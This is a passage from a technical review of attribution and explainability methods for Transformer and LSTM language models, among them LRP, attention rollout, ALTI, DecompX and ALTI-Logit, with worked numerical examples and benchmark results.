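The way relevance is divided among values, keys and queries in cross-attention affects the source share, because the values and keys come from the encoder and the queries come from the decoder. If the values receive all of a head's relevance, all of it goes to the source. If each product divides its relevance equally and softmax loses none, the values get half, the keys a quarter and the queries a quarter. The queries' quarter returns to the decoder and may end up with the target prefix. Both divisions give source and target shares that add up to 1, so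 conservation does not determine the source share. In 2022, researchers proposed rules that conserve relevance within attention.

The same objection applies to the method of Chefer and colleagues, which combines LRP with the gradients of the attention weights. For each layer $b$, it computes the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of the attention matrix $A^{(b)}$, rescaling the relevance after each product to restore the total. It then multiplies this relevance by the gradient of the chosen class score, sets negative results to zero and averages over the heads:

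$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)} \bar A^{(2)} \cdots \bar A^{(B)}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, and the row of $C$ for the classification token gives one score per input token. The gradient makes the maps differ between classes, but the scores are no longer shares of the output. On movie reviews, the method matched the passages people had marked as evidence better than the other methods tested did. When the researchers masked image pixels in order of relevance, average accuracy was 17.0% (lower is better), compared with 19.6% for the LRP head scores of 2019 and 41.9% for positive-only LRP. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) extended the approach to models with cross-attention.

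## 2020–2023: Keeping each word's contribution as a vector

The source shares of Voita and colleagues explain a logit, which is a single number. A hidden state has hundreds of neurons, and the 2017 translation study summed the relevance over all of them to get one score per word. Several other methods avoid this sum. Most compute a contribution vector for each word, which is the part of the hidden state that came from that word. They either summarise this vector in another way or keep it until the network's output weights turn it into a number.

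### What the sum over neurons explains

In the two-word example for the 2017 method, the hidden state is (6, −3). Word A contributes (4, 1) and word B contributes (2, −4), so A scores 5 and B scores −2.

These scores depend on the neurons' signs, which are arbitrary. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), multiplying a tanh neuron's incoming weights and bias by −1 flips the sign of its value. Multiplying its outgoing weights by −1 as well cancels the flip, so the network gives the same output for every input. The same method works for the hidden states of GRUs and LSTMs, and for the example's neurons, which have no activation function.

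Flipping the sign of the second neuron changes the hidden state to (6, 3), with A contributing (4, −1) and B contributing (2, 4). The components now sum to 3 for A and 6 for B. B therefore gets a negative score in one network and the highest score in the other, even though the two networks behave identically.

The sum correctly explains a readout that adds all the neurons with a weight of one, but the network has no such readout. The next layer in the example computes $v_1 - v_2$ before the flip and $v_1 + v_2$ after it. With these weights, A scores 3 and B scores 6 in both versions.

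In the 2017 double sum, only the outer sum, over the hidden neurons, is arbitrary. The inner sum, over the coordinates of a word's embedding, is safe because each term is a share of the same hidden neuron's value. Computing this inner sum for every hidden neuron gives the word's contribution vector.

In a Transformer, layer normalisation makes the sum of the neurons' values even less useful. It subtracts their mean, so the values always add up to zero before the learned scale and bias are applied. Word scores that conserve this sum would also add up to zero for every sentence.

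There are several other ways to summarise the same two vectors:

| Summary | Word A | Word B | After the flip | What the scores add up to |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Sum of neurons | 5 | −2 | 3 and 6 | The sum of the hidden neurons (3, or 9 after the flip) |
| Length | 4.12 | 4.47 | Same | Nothing in the network (8.60, while the state's length is 6.71) |
| Projection share | 0.47 | 0.53 | Same | 1 |
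| ALTI share | 0.43 | 0.57 | Same | 1, through normalisation |
| Next layer's weights | 3 | 6 | Same | The next layer's value (9) |

The projection share measures how far a word's vector extends in the direction of the hidden state, as a fraction of the state's length. These shares sum to 1 without rescaling, and a word whose vector points away from the state gets a negative share. ALTI, a method from 2022, uses distances instead. It sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest, so its total of 1 does not reflect conservation in the network.

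Lengths, projections and distances do not change under a sign flip, but they depend on the scale of the neurons. In a layer with ReLUs or no activation function, one can double a neuron's value and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output. Doing this to the second neuron changes the projection shares to 0.17 and 0.83 and the ALTI shares to 0.25 and 0.75, while the scores based on the next layer's weights remain 3 and 6.

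The contribution vectors conserve more than any of these summaries. They add up to the hidden state neuron by neuron, so for any weighted sum of neurons that a later layer computes, the words' scores add up to that sum.

### Splitting an LSTM state in two

Contribution vectors were in use for LSTMs before the Transformer methods. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which starts with a word or phrase that the user chooses. It then runs forward through the network and splits every hidden state and memory cell into two vectors:

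$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

The vector $\beta_t$ contains what came from the phrase alone. Everything else is in $\gamma_t$, including any interaction between the phrase and other words.

Each gate applies a sigmoid to a sum of up to four terms: the current word, the two parts of the previous hidden state and a bias. To divide the result, the method adds the terms one at a time, records how much each one changes the function's value, and averages over the possible orders. For tanh and two terms, the first one's share is

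$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 2$, the shares are 0.40 and 0.60, which add up to tanh(3), or about 1.

Each gate and the signal it multiplies are now sums of parts, so their product expands into many separate products. Those that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, go to $\beta$, and any that involve another word go to $\gamma$. The exception is the output gate, which Murdoch and colleagues treat as a fixed number because splitting it did not improve the results.

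This procedure gives gates some credit, unlike the signal-take-all rule. If "not" changes a gate that controls how the network stores "good", the effect appears in the score for the phrase "not good" but not in the score for either word alone. Subtracting the single-word scores from the phrase score isolates the interaction.

Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on an LSTM that classified 87.2% of movie reviews correctly. They compared the method's word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight. The correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, 0.51 for leave-one-out and 0.38 for Gradient × Input. On restaurant and business reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for contextual decomposition and slightly higher, at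 0.56, for an older way of decomposing the memory cell.

Those coefficients are the same in every sentence, so this test can't show whether a method handles context well. A second, more informative test used reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. It measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, Gradient × Input 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

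The two vectors always add up to the hidden state, but the division between them is approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) names two sources of error, which are how the method treats nonlinear functions and how it allocates credit between a phrase and its interactions. The treatment of nonlinear functions may also be why the method did badly on the 2019 subtraction problems. Because interactions are included in the "everything else" vector, the $\beta$ vectors of the single words do not add up to the hidden state. The method also needs a separate forward pass for every phrase.

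### Following attention through the layers

For Transformers, Abnar and Zuidema began with a simpler approach that uses no vectors at all. Attention rollout assumes that each hidden state is a weighted average of the states in the layer below. Half of the weight follows attention, averaged over the heads, and the other half follows the residual connection:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = \hat A^{(l)}\, \hat A^{(l-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

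The entry in row $i$ and column $k$ of $\tilde A^{(l)}$ is the share of input token $k$ in the state at position $i$. Suppose that in each of two layers the second position attends to the first with weight 0.6 and to itself with weight 0.4, while the first attends only to itself. With the residual connection, the second position's weights become 0.3 and 0.7. After two layers, the first token's share at the second position is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

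Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from a hidden state to each token. They tested both methods on a six-layer Transformer that predicted whether the next verb was singular or plural, using 2,000 sentences. In the last layer, the rank correlation with leave-one-out was 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for flow and 0.29 for raw attention weights. The good result did not carry over to a sentiment model, where all three had correlations with gradient scores below 0.15.

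They warn that in models that generate text from left to right, both methods favour the first tokens, because every later position can attend to them. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and tested it on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates attention and measures how the output changes. The comparison put rollout at a disadvantage because it ignores the model's output scores.

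*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets its results as propagation through attention, not as the exact evolution of the hidden states.

Attention weights have a similar problem to the sum over neurons. *On Identifiability in Transformers* examines BERT, a widely used Transformer encoder whose attention heads have 64 dimensions. The paper proves that when a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions, infinitely many sets of attention weights generally give exactly the same output. A rollout score can therefore depend on differences in the weights that don't affect the model's output.

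The same study instead measured contributions with hidden token attribution, which uses derivatives to calculate how sensitive a hidden state is to each input embedding. The derivatives pass through every component, including the attention weights and the feed-forward networks, so the method doesn't have to hold anything constant or combine separate layers. The study found that the context in BERT's hidden states comes mostly from nearby words. But the method is slow and, like Gradient × Input, can underestimate the contribution of words that act through saturated neurons.

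### The length of a contribution

Attention weights don't reflect the lengths of the value vectors they multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore measures the length of the weighted vector that each position adds. According to *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023), this analysis showed that a model may give a high attention weight to a token with a short vector, especially a frequent word that carries little information.

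*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extends the analysis to the whole attention block. Its output at position $i$ is a sum of one vector per input position, plus bias terms:

$$y_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \text{biases}, \qquad T_i(x_j) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, L\Big(\sum_h A_{ij}^h W^h x_j + [i=j]\, x_i\Big)$$

The matrix $W^h$ combines the value and output matrices of head $h$, and the bracket $[i=j]$ adds the residual connection at the token's own position. $L$ subtracts the mean and applies the learned scale of the layer normalisation, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation that the normalisation divides by. The equation is exact for a given sentence, but it treats $A$ and $\sigma_i$ as constants, although both depend on the sentence's words.

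This equation lets us compare the length of the vector from all other positions with that of the vector from the token's own position. The other positions' share was well below one half, so rollout overstates the mixing by weighting attention and the residual connection equally.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, added the layer normalisation that follows the feed-forward network, but left out the feed-forward network itself because it is nonlinear. They took the length of each contribution vector and multiplied the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout. To test the result, they calculated rank correlations with an unsigned form of Gradient × Input on BERT models for three tasks:

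| What each layer's matrix includes | Sentiment | Textual inference | Hate speech |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention weights with equal residual share | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths with residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Also the first layer normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Also the second one (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding the first layer normalisation ruined the scores, and adding the second restored them. The researchers found that a few neurons have extreme learned scales in both normalisations, but in opposite directions, and suspect that these effects partly cancel. This fits the rescaling problem described above, where a vector's length depends heavily on a few neurons with large values, even if the next step shrinks those values again.

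The correlations measure agreement with another explanation method, which could itself be wrong. GlobEnc was much faster than computing derivatives. On 256 sentences, a variant of hidden token attribution took about two hours, while all the methods in the table together took five seconds.

### Distances instead of lengths

ALTI uses the same contribution vectors as the 2021 analysis but replaces their lengths with distances. Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons. Length ignores the direction of a vector, and the usual formula squares each neuron's value, which gives extreme neurons even more weight. Their score depends on how close a contribution is to the block's output:

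$$s_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the two-word example, the hidden state (6, −3) has size 9. A's vector is 6 away from it and B's is 5 away. Subtracting these distances from 9 gives 3 for A and 4 for B, or shares of 0.43 and 0.57.

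Cutting off negative values has the same drawback as the positive-only LRP rule, and can also make the formula break down. If two words contribute 5 and −3 to a single neuron, the total is 2. Both contributions are further from 2 than 0 is, so both words get 0. Such a breakdown is unlikely in vectors with hundreds of neurons, but strong opposing contributions can still receive too little credit.

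Like rollout, ALTI multiplies the matrices of all layers. The researchers tested it by deleting the words with the highest scores and measuring the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. For BERT on movie-review sentences, the drop was 0.317 with ALTI, 0.223 with the best gradient method, 0.174 with GlobEnc and 0.074 with rollout. ALTI also had the largest drop on the other three datasets. Most of the improvement came from using distances instead of lengths. With the Euclidean measure for both, the drop was 0.134 with lengths and 0.300 with distances.

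They also compared ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. Such models make mostly the same predictions, but their neurons can have different signs, orders and scales. The words that ALTI ranked as most important overlapped more between models than the words that the gradient methods ranked as most important. This comparison is a practical but looser version of the sign-flip test, because the ten models are not exactly equivalent.

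ALTI explains the hidden state that is passed to the classifier but does not take the classifier itself into account. It therefore gives the same scores for every class, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge.

### What multiplying shares loses

Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each layer's vectors to one number per pair of positions before moving to the next layer. In the two-word example, ALTI attributes 43% of the hidden state to A and 57% to B, but no fixed pair of shares can be right for both $v_1 - v_2$ and $v_1 + v_2$. If the next layer computes $v_1 - v_2 = 9$, these shares give 3.9 to A and 5.1 to B, fairly close to the correct 3 and 6. If it computes $v_1 + v_2 = 3$, they give 1.3 and 1.7, while the correct values are 5 and −2.

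Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, solve this problem by carrying the vectors themselves through all the layers. At every layer $l$, they write the hidden state at position $i$ as a sum over the input tokens $k$:

$$x_i^{(l)} = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^{(l)}$$

At the input, each position contains only its own token. An attention block then mixes the vectors with the weights that it used for the hidden states:

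$$z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, W^h\, x_{j\leftarrow k}$$

This collects everything that came from token $k$, whichever position it passed through. The residual connection adds $x_{i\leftarrow k}$, and layer normalisation subtracts each vector's own mean and divides by the standard deviation of the full hidden state. As in the earlier methods, the attention weights and standard deviations are treated as constants.

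The feed-forward network needs an approximation. If a neuron's input is $z$ and its activation function is $f$, DecompX multiplies each token's share of $z$ by $f(z)/z$, so that the shares add up to the neuron's actual output. This is the ratio from the epsilon rule, and for the GELU function that BERT uses, it lies between 0 and 1.

However, the ratio can understate the effect of words that switch a neuron off. Suppose one word contributes 3 to a GELU neuron and another contributes −4. The total is −1, the output is −0.16, and DecompX assigns the words 0.48 and −0.63. Without the second word, the output would be almost 3, so that word lowered it by more than 3. Modarressi and colleagues note that using different ratios for different tokens might be more accurate, but they preferred a simple method whose vectors add up correctly.

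Biases don't come from any token, so DecompX divides them among the tokens. Each token's share is proportional to the absolute value of the dot product between its contribution and the bias. If the two-word example had a bias of (0, 1), the dot products would be 1 for A and −4 for B, so B would get 80% of the bias even though its contribution points the other way.

The classifier takes as input the final hidden state of a special token at the start of the text. DecompX also passes that state's contribution vectors through the classifier, which gives each token a signed score for each class. The scores for each class add up to its logit. The network's own weights thus replace the arbitrary sum over neurons in turning each vector into a score.

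### How much the readout matters

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX by masking the most important tokens and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaged over different amounts of masking. The table shows the results for BERT; a larger drop is better. The last three rows are for versions of the method with one part left out.

| Method | Sentiment | Textual inference | Question answering | Hate speech |
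|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

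DecompX was clearly the best method on all four tasks. In another test on the sentiment data, the researchers kept only the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. With DecompX's scores, accuracy fell by 2.64 percentage points from 92.89%, compared with 7.34 points for the next best vector method and 15.6 for the best gradient method.

When the researchers left out the classifier, they scored each token by the length of its final vector. On the sentiment task, this did worse than ALTI and even slightly worse than GlobEnc. Carrying exact vectors through twelve layers therefore helps little on this task if they are then reduced to lengths. Most of the gain came from measuring how the vectors affect the output.

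The comparison with gradients is less fair. The gradient scores were also vector lengths, so they had no signs, and a token that was evidence against the predicted class could be among the first masked. The 2016 study of topic classifiers had already shown how much signs help in deletion tests. Signed Gradient × Input would have been a better baseline, and the comparison also left out LRP.

Distributing the biases had little effect on the ranking, but it made the scores easier to read, because without it they don't add up to the logit and special tokens such as separators can have large scores.

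### Removing a value vector

Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), applies the idea of leave-one-out inside a single layer. The method, as described in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024), sets one token's value vector to zero, recomputes the layer and measures the cosine distance between the old and new hidden states at the position of interest. It repeats this for every token and rescales the distances to add up to 1.

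The attention weights in that layer stay the same because they depend on queries and keys. The recomputation includes the residual connections, both normalisations and the nonlinear feed-forward network, so the method doesn't have to approximate them. The homophone study extended Value Zeroing to speech models for this reason.

In the two-word example, removing A's contribution changes the direction of the hidden state by a cosine distance of 0.20, and removing B's changes it by 0.24. This gives shares of 0.45 and 0.55, close to the projection shares. However, cosine distance measures only direction. If two words contribute identical vectors and nothing else contributes, removing one leaves the direction unchanged, so both score zero.

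In the 2023 study, Value Zeroing outperformed other methods in tests of linguistic evidence, probing and faithfulness to the model. The method scores one layer at a time, and the study used rollout to combine the scores across layers. In the DecompX study, Value Zeroing did poorly for whole RoBERTa models, which are similar to BERT. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the original evaluation, which compared the scores with leave-one-out. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective alone may not change the sentiment, so leave-one-out can give both low scores. They acknowledge that differences between the two set-ups may also have contributed.

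### From hidden states to the next word

DecompX explains classifiers. For models that generate text, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, proposed ALTI-Logit, which starts from how a language model computes a logit. Each attention block and feed-forward network adds its output to the hidden state at the last position. The logit of a word $w$ is the dot product of the final state with a learned vector $U_w$, so one can divide it among the layers:

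$$\text{logit}_w = x^{(0)} \cdot U_w + \sum_l \text{attention}^{(l)} \cdot U_w + \sum_l \text{feed-forward}^{(l)} \cdot U_w$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding at the last position. As in the 2021 analysis, the attention term splits further into one vector per position, with attention weights and standard deviations held constant. The dot product of each vector with $U_w$ measures how much that position's state raised or lowered the logit in that layer.

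Those states already contain a mixture of tokens, so the method then uses ALTI to trace them to the input. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's state and a quarter of the second's, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The token's final score is the sum of these amounts over all layers.

The method uses the network's real readout at the top, which avoids the arbitrary sum, and ALTI's non-negative shares in the layers below. One pair of shares still can't fit every later calculation, so a token that pulled against an intermediate state gets no credit for doing so.

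Ferrando and colleagues keep the feed-forward updates as separate terms and don't trace them to words. They also leave the starting embedding and the biases out of the token scores, so the scores don't add up to the logit.

### Matching grammatical evidence

The researchers explained the difference between two logits, such as those of "has" and "have" after "A report about the Impressionists", and checked how high each method ranked the word that determines the right choice, here "report". They scored each method by averaging one divided by that word's rank, so a method scores 1 if it always ranks the word first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. In the table for GPT-2 Small, "Logit" is the same method without the ALTI step, and the second column gives the average distance in tokens between the evidence and the prediction.

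| Choice | Distance | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Leave-one-out | Gradient length | Gradient × Input | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "herself" or "himself" | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| "these children" or "these child" | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| "also" or "ever" after "even" | 3.2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Verb form, closest subjects | 8.0 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
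| Verb form, most distant subjects | 16.4 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Which of two names | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The paper states that Logit and ALTI-Logit explanations consistently align better with the evidence than gradients and leave-one-out do. This holds for averages over groups of tests, but not for every test. Of the 14 datasets for GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit scored best on seven and Logit on four, and the two tied for best on one, the choice between names. The length of the gradient scored best on the other two. ALTI-Logit did worse than a random ranking on the choice between "also" and "ever".

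The ALTI step helped most when the evidence was far from the prediction, plausibly because information from a distant word has more chances to pass through other positions. In the test with "these", the evidence is the last token before the prediction. Its influence can reach the output through its own residual connection and feed-forward networks, which the token scores leave out, so the method probably misses part of the word's effect.

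The study's analysis supports this explanation. One neuron in a late feed-forward network of GPT-2 Small raised the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that", and another did the reverse after "these" or "those". ALTI-Logit can measure what such a neuron adds to the logit, but it doesn't show that "these" activated the neuron.

Like the earlier verb tests, this one depends on the assumption that the model uses the grammatical evidence, but two findings make that more plausible. In GPT-2 XL, the evidence tended to contribute less to the correct choice when the model chose wrongly. And in sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", "Evelyn" had its main effect in layers 10 and 11 of GPT-2 Small, according to ALTI-Logit. Other researchers had already changed the model's computations in experiments and identified heads in those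 layers that raise or lower the logit of the correct name.

Ferrando and colleagues also applied the logit calculation to translation. They measured how much each source position's encoder state changed the logit of a given target word, which addresses the objection that attention weights are the same for every candidate word. On 508 German-English sentence pairs with human alignments, the error rate in the best layer was 26.0% for their method, 48.6% for attention weights, 41.4% for vector lengths and 36.4% for averaged gradients. For a larger multilingual model, the error rate was 27.3% for their method and 96.4% for attention weights.

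*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* later extended ALTI-Logit to Llama language models and compared it with LRP.

### Forward vectors and backward relevance

DecompX and LRP look like opposites, because one carries vectors forward and the other carries relevance backward. But once the attention weights, standard deviations and activation ratios are constants, everything between token $k$ and the classifier's output is a single matrix $M_k$. If $w$ holds the output weights for a class, the token's score without biases is

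$$w^\top (M_k x_k) = (M_k^\top w)^\top x_k$$

The left side first computes the contribution vector and then applies the output weights, as DecompX does. The right side starts at the output and works back to the word. It is the epsilon rule without a stabiliser, provided that LRP applies signal-take-all to the attention weights and treats the standard deviations as constants. Under these conditions, the two methods give identical word scores and differ only in how they handle biases.

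A single forward run of DecompX gives contribution vectors for every hidden state, and one can apply any weighted sum to them later. Getting the same vectors for one BERT state with LRP would take a backward pass for each of its 768 neurons.

However, one LRP pass also scores every neuron between the output and the input, and every coordinate of the word embeddings. DecompX treats each embedding as a unit and gives no such scores. It also needs a vector for each pair of positions, so a 500-token text requires 250,000 vectors per layer. Modarressi and colleagues did not have the resources to test it on large language models.

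Neither DecompX nor ALTI-Logit gives a word credit for setting the attention weights. In the sentence about the lake, the second "Lee" indicates that the missing name is "Evelyn". If it does this by directing attention to "Evelyn", both methods assign the credit to "Evelyn" rather than to "Lee". Signal-take-all similarly gave no relevance to the moneybag that opened a gate for the coins.

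## 2022: Where attention and normalisation break conservation

The methods that carry contribution vectors treat attention weights and standard deviations as constants because this turns most of a Transformer into weighted sums. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) arrived at the same two constants by examining in which layers plain Gradient × Input scores stop adding up to the output. They found that this happens in the attention head and layer normalisation.

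### Gradient × Input as a propagation rule

One can apply Gradient × Input at any layer of a network, not just at the words. Suppose a layer turns the inputs $x_i$ into the outputs $y_j$, and $f$ is the output of the whole network. The relevances on the two sides of the layer are

$$R(x_i) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad R(y_j) = y_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

Let $d_{ij}$ be the derivative of output $y_j$ with respect to input $x_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient of an input is the sum of the output gradients, each multiplied by its $d_{ij}$. In terms of relevance, this means

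$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, d_{ij}}{y_j}\; R(y_j)$$

This has the form of an LRP rule, in which each output passes fractions of its relevance to the inputs. For a weighted sum, $d_{ij}$ is the weight $w_{ij}$, and the formula is the epsilon rule without a stabiliser. For other layers, Ali and colleagues check whether $\sum_i R(x_i)$ equals $\sum_j R(y_j)$. If the two sums are equal in every layer, the word scores add up to the output.

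Whether Gradient × Input conserves relevance in a layer depends on how the outputs change when all the inputs grow by 1%. If the outputs also grow by 1%, as they do in a weighted sum without a bias, the layer conserves relevance. A product of two inputs grows by about 2%, so Gradient × Input doubles the relevance there. If the outputs don't change, the relevances of the inputs add up to zero.

### The surplus in an attention head

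An attention head computes a weighted sum, but its weights also depend on the input:

$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at an attended position. The softmax computes the weight $A_{ij}$ from $s_{ij}$, the matching score between the key of $x_j$ and the query of the attending vector $x'_i$. In self-attention, the attending and attended vectors are the same set. In a translation model's cross-attention, the attending vectors come from the decoder and the attended vectors from the encoder. The formula omits the value matrix, which Ali and colleagues treat as a separate linear layer.

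Their first proposition compares the relevance that enters the head with the relevance that leaves it:

$$\sum_j R(x_j) + \sum_i R(x'_i) = \sum_i R(y_i) + 2\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(s_i, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

The last term is the surplus. $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ is a covariance over the attended positions, with the attention weights of position $i$ as probabilities. For each coordinate, it measures whether positions with higher matching scores also have higher values.

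The covariance appears twice because both the keys and the queries affect the scores. If all vectors grow by 1%, the scores grow by about 2%, and attention shifts further towards the positions that already had the highest scores. If those positions have different values from the others, the output changes by more or less than the 1% it would change by with fixed attention weights. The published proposition assumes that scores and vectors average zero, but the derivation in the appendix works without this assumption because both of its extra terms are the same covariance either way.

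A small attention head shows how large the surplus can be. Its vectors have one coordinate. The attended tokens have the values 1 and −1, and the attending token has the value 1. Each matching score is the attending token's value times the attended token's value, so the scores are 1 and −1, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.76.

| | Gradient × Input | Constant attention weights |
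|---|---:|---:|
| First attended token | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| Second attended token | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Attending token | 0.42 | 0 |
| Total | 1.60 | 0.76 |

The covariance is 0.42, so Gradient × Input distributes 0.84 more than the head produced. The surplus is zero if all scores are equal, all attended vectors are the same, or one position gets all the attention. Ali and colleagues expect a nonzero covariance in practice, because the scores are computed from the same vectors that the head adds up. The explanation then gives an attention head too much or too little weight, depending on the sign of the covariance.

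### The collapse in normalisation

Apart from its learned scale and bias, layer normalisation computes the following, where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

The second proposition gives the relevance that remains after Gradient × Input has passed through this step:

$$\sum_k R(x_k) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_k R(y_k)$$

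With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, the bracket is 0.00001/1.00001. About one part in 100,000 of the relevance survives.

This happens because normalisation removes the scale of its inputs. If all inputs grow by 1%, so does the standard deviation, and the output stays the same apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves more generally that if two functions each conserve relevance, the relevances for their quotient, including those of the biases, add up to zero, because the numerator contributes the full value and the denominator subtracts it.

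The individual relevances needn't be small. Suppose a token has three features, 5, 2 and −1, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2.45. The first feature then normalises to 1.22. To explain this value, Gradient × Input assigns relevances of 0.34, −0.27 and −0.07 to the three features, which add up to zero. Holding the standard deviation constant gives 1.36, −0.27 and 0.14, which add up to 1.22 before rounding.

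The zero total directly affects word scores in a language model. *Playing the Network Backward* describes how layer normalisation links a token's features through their mean and variance. A word's score is the sum over its features, so if a network normalises each embedding first, Gradient × Input gives every word a score of almost exactly zero.

The 2022 paper uses different indexing. There, $N$, the number of values averaged, is the number of tokens, and the mean and variance are taken over a channel, which is one feature at many positions. The algebra works for any set of numbers, but with that indexing the relevance would cancel between words within each feature, whereas in a language model it cancels between features within each word.

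How often the relevance collapses depends on where the network normalises. BERT normalises after adding the residual connection, so every path goes through each normalisation. GPT-2 normalises the input of each block, so relevance can bypass these steps through the residual connections, but every path goes through a final normalisation before the output.

### Two constants and two rules

Ali and colleagues repair both layers by holding part of the computation constant during the backward pass. With fixed attention weights, the head is a weighted sum, and the epsilon rule without a stabiliser applies to each coordinate:

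$$R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{x_j A_{ij}}{\sum_m x_m A_{im}}\; R(y_i)$$

With a fixed standard deviation, normalisation only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a constant. The constant cancels, which leaves

$$R(x_k) = \sum_l \frac{x_k\left(\delta_{kl} - \frac{1}{N}\right)}{\sum_m x_m\left(\delta_{ml} - \frac{1}{N}\right)}\; R(y_l)$$

where $\delta_{kl}$ is 1 if $k = l$ and 0 otherwise. In a language model, $N$ should be the number of features.

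Nobody has to program these formulas. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, has a function called `detach()` that leaves a number unchanged but makes the gradient calculation treat it as a constant. One adds it in two places:

$$y_i = \sum_j [A_{ij}]_{\texttt{detach()}}\; x_j, \qquad y_k = \frac{x_k - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\big[\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\big]_{\texttt{detach()}}}$$

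The model's predictions stay the same, and an ordinary run of Gradient × Input now gives the LRP scores. This also avoids the indexing problem, since the model's own code computes the mean. With both changes, there are fewer gradients to compute, so an explanation on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, took 0.012 seconds instead of 0.017.

The attention rule is the signal-take-all rule for gated networks, with the attention weight as the gate and the attended vector as the signal. Ali and colleagues cite the earlier work on the signal-take-all rule in support, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that detaching the gate implements the rule exactly.

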